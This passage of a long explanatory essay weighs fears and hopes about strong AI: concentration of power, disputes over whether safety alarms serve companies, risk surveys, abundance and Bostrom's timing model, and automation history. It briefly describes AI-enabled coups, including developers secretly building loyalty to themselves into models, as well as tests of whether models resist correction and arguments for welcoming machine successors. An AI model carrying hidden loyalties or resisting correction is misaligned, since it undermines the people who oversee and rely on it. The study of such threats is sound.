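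These examples only partly support the objection. Pensions come from the taxes of workers who expect pensions of their own, so the people with economic power have an interest in keeping the system going. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes and employs its citizens. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens' taxes less, but no country has yet tried doing without its citizens' work altogether.

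Another objection is that people would notice and resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption, but people can interrupt it. Lichtenberg cites a count of at least 75 data-centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

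Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to defeat much of that resistance. Officials made the same argument against the Lancashire machine-breakers in 1779. A ban in one county may simply move a data centre to the next. Still, voters have far more leverage while employers and treasuries need them than they would afterwards. The objection is therefore good if people act early, but it gets weaker the longer they wait.

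### A few people in charge of the machines

The fear that AI will concentrate power applies even if somebody succeeds in making very capable machines obedient, because those machines could give great power to the people they obey.

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 a coup by hardliners in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Kulveit and colleagues argue that soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that harms the population too badly risks losing their support. A ruler with obedient machines could do without that support. The same machines could watch the whole population and break up a protest before it grew.

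*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people might use AI to seize power. A head of government might replace officials and soldiers with machines loyal to one person. A developer might secretly build loyalty to itself into models that others use to run their armies or ministries. A small group might keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan a coup.

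People who control money and talent can override formal safeguards. In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan recalls how OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, the company's main funder, had no formal control over the board but offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board's job was to restrain him, and it could not do so, whether or not the dismissal was justified.

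Competition is the best answer to this fear. Several companies have models of similar ability, and rivals have usually matched a new model within months. Cheap AI also gives ordinary people legal advice, translation and programming that once only the rich could afford.

Competition between AI companies may not protect people enough. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up. Even without a single winner, everyone else could become dependent on five competing companies. Customers could switch between them but couldn't easily do without all of them.

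Competition also makes the other fears worse. A company that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power has a reason to hurry and do fewer safety checks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that worry about OpenAI and China sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" and could help to justify pressing on (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Releasing the most capable models to everyone would reduce their makers' power, but nobody could recall a dangerous one. A single, closely guarded project would be easier to stop, but it would give enormous power to whoever ran it.

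This fear requires less of the machines than the fear of losing control does. They have to be reliable enough to replace soldiers and officials, and replacing soldiers also requires good robots, but they don't have to be smarter than everyone or have aims of their own.

### Whether the alarm serves the companies

Many of the loudest warnings come from people who are building the technology, which makes some listeners suspicious. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence helps AI companies by making their products seem immensely powerful, which attracts investors. It also presents their executives as reluctant guardians whom the public cannot do without, and draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as through software that directs warehouse workers' every movement.

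O'Sullivan supports the last point with two examples from regulation. A 2023 American executive order mentioned labour and discrimination, but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Britain created a taskforce on extreme risks from the most advanced systems. He concludes that these predictions do more to gain power for the people who make them than to warn anyone about machines.

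He concedes that the writers who first worked out these scenarios clarified real questions about control and long-term risk, and he objects mainly to how companies and politicians use their ideas. His own worry about data centre owners gaining power is close to the fear of concentrated power. He disagrees about which danger deserves attention and who should decide what to do about it.

Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as marketing. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had criticised that company as well. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his warning that AI systems would soon be able to "acquire real power and resources".

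Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so he was warning about where competition might lead rather than reporting misconduct. The view that the alarm is only a sales pitch also fits poorly with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and with Russell, who made his argument from a university.

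Executives can still profit from a danger that others sincerely fear. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A slower pace would hurt their companies in some ways, but it could also protect those already in the lead from newcomers. If warnings were meant to win the public's confidence, they have failed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey, found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

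A speaker's motive matters most when listeners can't check the claim for themselves. Anyone can check Russell's reasoning about the off switch without knowing who pays him. Few people outside Anthropic can check what its staff say about unreleased models, so O'Sullivan's suspicion is more useful for judging those claims.

### How many people share the fear

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers. They got answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, though most of those they contacted did not reply. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

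Grace and colleagues asked another group, chosen at random, for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median answer was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the answer should not have been higher than the 5 per cent given for the broader question. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The survey shows that the fear was common among specialists, but not whether the typical researcher's figure was 5 or 10 per cent.

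Some prominent individuals give higher estimates. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Next Web. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because a catastrophe might leave many survivors and Hubinger's estimate covers only the next decade.

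A Quinnipiac University poll asked members of the public how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. The combined 73 per cent who were very or somewhat concerned is a large share, but somebody who thinks extinction very unlikely could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" cause it.

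In the same poll, 52 per cent of American respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents. The first answer covers terrorists and criminals as well as would-be dictators, so it doesn't measure fear of concentrated power alone.

The AP-NORC poll, run by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, measured opinion on the pace of AI development, not on extinction. Researchers interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the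 same about protecting workers.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast". Liberals and conservatives have only recently differed much in their concern about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives by September 2026.

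Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys about AI. In all five, more people were worried than hopeful, though the size of the worried group changed with the wording of the question. Roser also found that many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one. In a Pew Research Center survey, 37 per cent did so, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

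### What a probability of extinction can show

By putting the risk above 10 per cent, Hubinger tells people how seriously he takes it more precisely than he could with words like "possible" or "serious". Others can also use the figure to check whether his conduct fits his beliefs. He could consistently stay at Anthropic if he thinks his work there lowers the risk, while someone who thought the work made no difference would find staying harder to justify. Even an inexact figure can guide decisions, since a government that accepted only a tenth of his estimate would still have good reason to spend heavily on prevention.

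But his figure is one person's judgement of arguments like Russell's, including how likely each premise is to hold. It can't be measured the way an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire, by counting fires in similar houses, because nobody can count similar civilisations that built superintelligence. Two people could agree about every experiment so far and still give figures of 1 and 50 per cent.

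Ten similar estimates are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because researchers at the same company read the same papers and talk to one another. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the more than 100 million views of Coxon's resignation post are little evidence of whether he is right.

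Waiting will not settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1 per cent, and an observer starts out thinking each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the first forecaster had given that result a 90 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent, so the observer should now think the second about 52 per cent likely to be right (0.99/(0.99 + 0.90)). If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Observers could learn much sooner whose judgement to trust by checking forecasts of smaller events, such as whether next year's models will resist correction in tests.

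## The case for welcoming strong AI

Most people who welcome strong AI accept that it could be dangerous but think the benefits justify some risk. They hope for wealth, free time and cures for diseases. Some add that delay means more deaths from illnesses that more capable machines might cure. A few would welcome machines that surpassed people even if those machines eventually replaced humanity.

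### Abundance and the 15-hour week

The classic statement of the hope for abundance is John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). As the Great Depression began, Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, if there were no major wars or large increases in population. People would then have enough, and he expected them to share the remaining work in 15-hour weeks, partly because most would still want something to do.

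He was right about living standards. Output per person is now about seven times its 1929 level in the United States and more than four times its 1930 level in Britain, despite a world war and a much larger population.

He was much less accurate about hours. The average American worked about 2,300 hours in 1929 and works about 1,800 now. A 15-hour week is 780 hours a year, so American hours have fallen only about a third of the way to his prediction. Germans work some of the shortest hours in the world, partly because so many have part-time jobs, and they still average about 26 hours a week.

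Americans could have taken far more of their gains as free time. If every hour of work produces the same amount, a 15-hour week today would support about three times the living standard of 1929. *Revisiting Keynes*, edited by Pecchi and Piga, collects essays by economists on why people chose otherwise. Higher pay lets people afford more time off, but it also means they give up more money for each hour they don't work. Some wants also grow with other people's incomes. For example, a house near a good school costs more when the neighbours get richer. Keynes knew that the wish to be ahead of others might have no limit, but he expected it to matter less than it has.

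Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that working hours stopped falling after the 1980s because of inequality, with the well-off taking most of the productivity gains. This helps explain why ordinary workers did not cut their hours, but it can't be the whole explanation, since many of the best-paid people also work long hours and could easily afford to stop.

Inequality is a bigger problem for the hope that strong AI will bring abundance. The workers Keynes wrote about earned their share of the gains through wages, which machines might reduce to almost nothing. The reply is that, with abundance, sharing would take only a small part of output. If output per person rose tenfold, a 10 percent tax on it could give everybody today's average income and leave the other 90 percent to the owners of the machines. The arithmetic is sound, but the tax works only if a government is still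 able and willing to collect it.

### Life without necessary work

Keynes was uneasy about the leisure he predicted. He thought people had spent too long learning "to strive and not to enjoy", and that an ordinary person with no special talents would find it hard to fill the time.

Kurt Vonnegut turned this worry into a novel, *Player Piano* (1952), in which a small class of engineers and managers runs automated factories. Most other men can choose only between the army and a corps that mends roads. They have comfortable houses full of appliances, but they feel worthless. Some of them revolt and smash the machines, but before long they are happily repairing a soft-drink dispenser, seemingly because they missed being useful more than they hated machines.

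Research on unemployment partly supports Vonnegut. In 2009, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people, compared with 16 per cent of those with jobs. People's mental health also tended to worsen when they lost a job and improve when they found one, so the difference isn't only due to troubled people having more difficulty getting hired. In Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930, the unemployed had plenty of free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before.

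But unemployed people also lose income and live among neighbours who expect them to work. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they retired. Their days changed very little, but they were no longer expected to have a job. In a 2019 British study, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found that eight hours or less of paid work a week benefited mental health about as much as a full-time job, which suggests that Keynes's 15 hours would be plenty.

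These studies give reason to worry about a world like Vonnegut's, where a few people still do the work that everyone respects. They are weaker evidence about a world where nobody has to work, because the shame of being idle might disappear there.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which machines do everything better than people. Many unpaid activities would then lose their practical purpose too. A parent might have no reason to teach a child to read, or a runner to train for health. Bostrom argues that people could still have pleasure, friendship, traditions and goals they set themselves, as chess players do now. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that most readers will react to these scenarios with "yuck".

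Disgust at an unfamiliar way of life is weak evidence that people would dislike living it. People already choose to do things that machines could do for them, such as climbing a mountain that has a cable car. But those climbers may also be doctors or parents whom others depend on, and a pastime can't replace that. No one yet knows whether people could be content without being needed, since almost everyone who has lived a life of leisure has had other people to look after or impress.

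### Decades of medicine in a few years

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, based his hopes for AI mainly on biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. He thought they could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. That might include preventing or curing nearly all infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

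Amodei did not expect intelligence alone to do this. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so an experiment on ageing mice takes time however clever its designer is. Some questions need data that nobody has, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow progress, and no amount of intelligence can overcome the laws of physics. He therefore expected a tenfold acceleration rather than a thousandfold one. He also expected machines to get round some of these limits over time, for example by designing laboratory tests that replace slow trials on animals.

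He is optimistic because he believes that a few discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that a larger number of talented researchers would make them sooner. Biologists noticed the unusual stretches of bacterial DNA now called CRISPR in 1987, but took about 25 years to turn the mechanism into a tool for editing genes. Much of that time passed before anyone had the right idea, and little of it was spent waiting for slow experiments to finish.

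Clinical trials are harder to speed up than research. Suppose a new drug needs five years of research and seven years of trials. If research becomes ten times as fast but trials take as long as before, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5, so the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast. For this reason, Bostrom (2026) doubts in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that AI just short of strong AI would quickly lower death rates.

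Amodei can reply that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. A standard trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to detect a treatment that raises survival from 50 to 55 per cent, but only about 20 if the treatment raises it to 90 per cent. A trial that small would probably miss a side effect that harms one patient in a thousand, so regulators would still have reason to move carefully. But hospitals can test many drugs at the same time. The first cures would be years away, but later ones could arrive much faster than cures do now.

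### The benefits so far

Software is an early test of how much such bottlenecks matter, because AI has greatly sped up one stage of the work, coding. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. They started 50 per cent more projects but released only 30 per cent more software. App stores received more new apps without a matching rise in downloads, so even the 30 per cent may overstate what customers gained.

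*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found one cause in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review each code change and sent more code back for revision. Better AI might relieve this by writing cleaner code or reviewing it. For now, the results support Amodei's caution about what intelligence doesn't speed up.

AI's effect on the whole economy is small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent. Spending on them was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Including the effect of people feeling richer from the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. These figures exclude any benefit from using AI, including gains in productivity, whose signs Furman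 calls "debatable and not large". At the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also found that AI had only a small effect on productivity, and thought the recent pickup in productivity had begun for other reasons.

AI might give everyone services that only richer families could afford, such as private tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate school. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that lecturers designed raised exam results by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The true effect could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations. Most students sat these exams on paper and under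 supervision, so they could not have copied from the AI.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial with English teenagers, found a similar gain of 0.33 in science. But 31 per cent of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the group without the tutor, which could have distorted the comparison.

Other trials found no benefit. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes one in which students who practised with AI attempted fewer practice questions and did no better than the other students on an exam taken without it.

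One explanation is that students learn less when AI does the thinking for them. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on schools, found that AI helps students while they use it but has mixed effects once they work alone. Tools that guide students through the steps looked more promising than tools that just give answers.

Guidance doesn't reliably solve the problem, though. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also includes a trial in which students who used AI with a structured method gained 0.86 standard deviations, while those who used it freely gained almost nothing. But in the trial where students attempted fewer practice questions, those with guided access did slightly worse than those with no AI, though the difference could have been chance. AI can teach, but a school that buys an AI tutor can't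 yet be confident that its pupils will learn more.

### Successors instead of servants

Hans Moravec, who called intelligent machines humanity's children, thought the machines' own achievements would be worth having, apart from benefits to people such as cures and tutors. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took a similar view in his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, where he urged people to prepare for machine successors and not resist them.

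In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable because humanity has no single government that could stop it, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. This argument, even if correct, does not show that succession will be good. Sutton welcomes it because he sees people as one stage in a longer story, in which the universe produced stars, then life, and now minds designed by other minds. He thinks people can choose to be proud of their part in it, as parents are proud of a child.

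This view assumes that whatever makes human life valuable, such as knowledge, creativity or happiness, could exist in a machine and would be worth just as much there. It also assumes that more capable machines would have it. The second assumption is much weaker, because a machine could be brilliant at calculating digits of pi and never do anything else.

The case for welcoming machines as humanity's successors depends partly on whether they would have minds, as strong AI in Searle's sense would. If running a program is not enough for a mind, they might write symphonies that no conscious being hears. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared a world of technological marvels without conscious beings to a Disneyland with no children.

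Defenders of succession can reply that the successors might be conscious, curious and kind. Anyone who still rejected them for being made of silicon would have trouble explaining why the material matters. This reply is strong if the machines are like that, but nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious, and a mistake might be permanent.

The comparison with children also leaves out what happens to the parents. People hope that their children will outlive them, but they don't want to be pushed aside by them. Moravec's answer was that people could move their minds into machines and join the successors. He thought a person was a pattern and not a particular body, but those who disagree would regard the copy as somebody else.

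### What waiting costs

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people alive now, not future generations or conscious machines. About 170,000 of them die every day. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines is safe.

In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising the average to about 1,400 years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once is *x*, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. That threshold depends on the huge gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40,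 and the highest acceptable risk would drop to 33 per cent.

A comparison between building superintelligence immediately and never building it leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent now and safety research halves it every year. In Bostrom's model, 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. The first year of delay cuts the risk by ten percentage points, the second by five and the third by 2.5, which is about the share of people who die that year. The best wait is therefore between two and three years, and a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 2.6.

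If research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, the first year of delay lowers the risk by just 0.2 percentage points, so going ahead at once is the best choice in the model. Slow progress on safety is therefore a reason to hurry unless the risk is very high. If the risk is 80 per cent, the same rate of progress justifies waiting about 14 years.

Bostrom's model overestimates the harm of a short delay. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, but the model assumes 2.5 per cent. This constant death rate gives the right average lifespan, but it has too many people dying soon and too few in old age. With the real rate, it would be worth waiting about four years in the example where the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year.

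Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out everyone who might live in the future and never mentions asking people's permission. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes such a risk. Bostrom acknowledges leaving out future people, and notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be right if future people were counted. A defender could add that nobody has asked dying people whether they consent to a delay. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from developing strong AI quickly, while healthy young people can wait longer.

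That is a fair point about whose interests a delay serves, but the objection about consent still stands. A company that builds a machine with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone is choosing to put them in danger, whereas nobody decides that people should die of old age.

The trade-off would change if less capable AI could deliver the cures. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years. If tools well short of superintelligence could fulfil Amodei's hopes for medicine, those hopes could be a reason to wait.

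### Welcome, but more slowly

In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing strong AI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers would learn most about safety from the finished machine. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he entered AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies and governments to slow it enough to steer it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts AI's great promise instead of arguing for it. This is true of the new essay, but Amodei argued his case about biology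 in some detail in 2024.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

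The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low, but the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Even a delay that is expensive for one company can make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

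Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use each new model to develop better ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If it kept to this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks in Lifland's model, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that a law require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

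Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China, because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small and mentions international agreements only briefly.

By Bostrom's way of counting, this disagreement can determine whether a delay is worthwhile. If a three-day delay held back every cure by three days, about 510,000 people would die waiting, and the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.006 percentage points. A ten-year delay would lead to about 620 million deaths and would have to lower the chance by about 7.5 points. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent could think that worthwhile if ten years of research would remove most of the danger. If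 the risk is 1 per cent, a ten-year delay could be worthwhile only if people not yet born are also counted.

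## Whether the failure of past predictions says anything about AI

Both the hope of abundance and the fear of becoming useless assume that machines could take over most paid work. A common reply is that people have predicted this for two hundred years and have always been wrong. Schlott (2026) calls history a helpful guide in a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, titled *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary, But History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better*. *Will AI Take All Of Our Jobs* (Virk, 2026) calls the prediction a myth because it ignores how technology makes workers more productive and moves them into other work.

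The strength of this reply depends on why the old predictions failed. Reasons that apply to any machine should protect workers from strong AI too, but reasons that depended on what older machines could not do may no longer hold.

### The jobs nobody could foresee

False alarms are better evidence when somebody can explain the mistake behind them. The pseudonymous blogger Polemic Paine (2026), in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, starts with farming, which employed about nine in ten working Americans in 1790 and employs under 2 per cent today. A farmer who heard this in 1790 would have expected mass unemployment, because he knew which jobs would go and could not have imagined dog groomers or people who repair phones. The men digging railway cuttings in the 1830s might have foreseen that coaching inns would lose business, but they could hardly have foreseen the package holidays that grew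 out of Thomas Cook's first railway excursion in 1841.

Someone who fears AI because they can't think what people would do instead is making the same mistake as the old forecasters. The inference from past failed predictions is strongest against this particular worry, and is a good answer to it.

The failure of past predictions does not show that there will always be enough new jobs. Suppose somebody knew only that five waves of alarm about machines had all been false. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that puts the chance that the next alarm is true, after *n* false ones, at 1/(*n* + 2), which here is one in seven. The rule is crude and five is a rough count, but a one-in-seven chance of lasting mass unemployment would worry most governments. The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, which people who fear strong AI deny.

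The old forecasters were also less wrong than they look, because machines did reduce the hours people had to work. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, points out that the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. If everyone had kept working 67 hours, about 37 per cent fewer workers could have done the same work. Rising pay let people take the difference as free time. But the normal week had hardly shortened since the war, so Leontief worried that any further loss of work might mean unemployment.

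### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo once held a view much like Polemic Paine's. If a new machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many, some of the workers lose their jobs. But their employer still has the capital that paid them and will use it to hire people to make something else. Ricardo agreed with Adam Smith that people's wants, apart from food, have no clear limit, so there would always be something else to make.

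In 1821, Ricardo added a chapter to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* explaining why he no longer believed that machinery benefits all classes. He argued that building a machine can use up the fund that pays wages.

In his example, a capitalist has £20,000. Buildings and tools make up £7,000 of it, and the other £13,000 is a stock of food and other necessities that supports his workers for a year. They produce £15,000 worth of new necessities. He lives on £2,000 of this, a profit of 10 per cent on his capital, and starts the next year with £13,000 again. One year he has half his workers build a machine instead.

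| | Before | Year of building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on labour | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| New machine built | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

When the machine is finished, the capitalist has only £7,500 worth of necessities, because only half the men have been making them. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 to employ labour, about 42 per cent of what he spent before. But his capital is still £20,000, and his profit is still £2,000 as long as the machine and the remaining workers produce £7,500 a year. Ricardo concluded that the workers' opinion that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

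Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reconstructed the example with modern methods and found sets of strong assumptions under which it works. In one version, the machine is useful on some of the land but not on the worst land in use. They argue that such harm need not be rare in practice, because the assumptions mainly serve to isolate the effect.

They also show how spending could undo the harm. In their version, the machine's extra output goes to landlords. If that output is worth £8,250 a year and the landlords spend it all on handmade luxuries, £7,500 is left for wages after the maker's 10 per cent profit, which is the amount the workers had lost.

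Ricardo himself expected workers to recover in the long run. He wrote that inventions arrive gradually and mostly affect how people invest new savings, without taking away capital that already employs workers. He added that machines make goods cheaper, so owners can save more without living any worse, and their savings employ more people.

For example, suppose cheaper goods let the capitalist live as well as before on £1,500, so he can save £500 a year and invest it at 10 per cent. The new capital makes up the lost £7,500 in ten years if all of it pays wages, or in fifteen if half goes into machines. Ricardo thought the share that went into machines would rise over time, so demand for labour would grow, but more slowly than capital.

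He still opposed discouraging machinery, because owners would then take their capital abroad, and it would employ nobody at home. Capital that stayed would always employ someone, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" or made without it. In 1821 this assumption was too obvious to need defending, but the recovery depends on it. If new capital needed no workers, the capitalist could go on saving for ever without hiring anyone.

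The premise has been weakening for a long time. In 1979 Leontief described a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty men per shift. AI companies still need people to build data centres and make chips, so the premise has not failed yet, but it would if strong AI with capable robots could do that work too.

### What happened to the horses

Ricardo also described a case in which a farm produces more but its workers are worse off. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that horses fed on the food he gives fifty of them would raise a larger crop. He profits by replacing the fifty men, who lose their food as well as their jobs. They might find work in manufacturing or as servants, but only if his extra income is large enough to employ them.

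Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would become less important in production "just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased" until tractors had replaced all the horses.

Horses did well out of technology until about 1900. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay by an economist on the forum LessWrong, describes how often people wrongly expected them to become obsolete. A horse can pull about 50 times as much weight along a canal as on a road, so some people expected canals to put horses out of work. But cheap transport created so much more trade that demand for horses held up. Railways nearly ended the coaching trade between Liverpool and Manchester, where the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But they also brought passengers and goods to stations,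 and horses were needed to take them onward. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Machines replaced horses even though, as of 1900, every prediction of the horse's decline had been wrong. The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million by 1958. Horses were as strong as ever, but engines had improved until they could do nearly everything a horse did, so horses had no other work to move to.

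The country as a whole gained. Steckel and White (2012) estimate in *Engines of Growth* that mechanising farms raised American GDP by more than 8 per cent. Farmers could also grow other crops on most of the 93 million acres that had fed horses and mules in 1915.

Economists usually measure productivity by dividing output by the number of workers. Leontief noticed that if they had divided each harvest by the number of horses, horses would have seemed to become more productive as tractors replaced them. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that workers are safe from replacement.

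People can learn a much wider range of work than horses can, which protects them well against a machine that does only a few things. They also own property and vote. Leontief wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote, and he wanted them to vote for shorter hours and more income support. Property and votes could help people cope with losing their work, but they are not a reason to think people will keep it. People also have more at stake, because they still need a living when they are unemployed, whereas horse numbers could fall as owners stopped breeding them.

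Leontief's timing was poor, and so was his argument in a 1982 article that "past experience cannot serve as a reliable guide" now that computers were taking over mental work (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). Zeytoon-Nejad's *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes much the same distinction between machines that replace physical effort and machines that replace thinking.

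Leontief's failed forecast shows that machines can do mental work without replacing workers the way tractors replaced horses. A payroll program does mental work, but like a threshing machine, it can do few other jobs. The comparison with horses becomes a serious warning only when a machine can do nearly every job a worker could move to, and none of the machines that caused the earlier false alarms came close to that.

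### How long people keep new tasks

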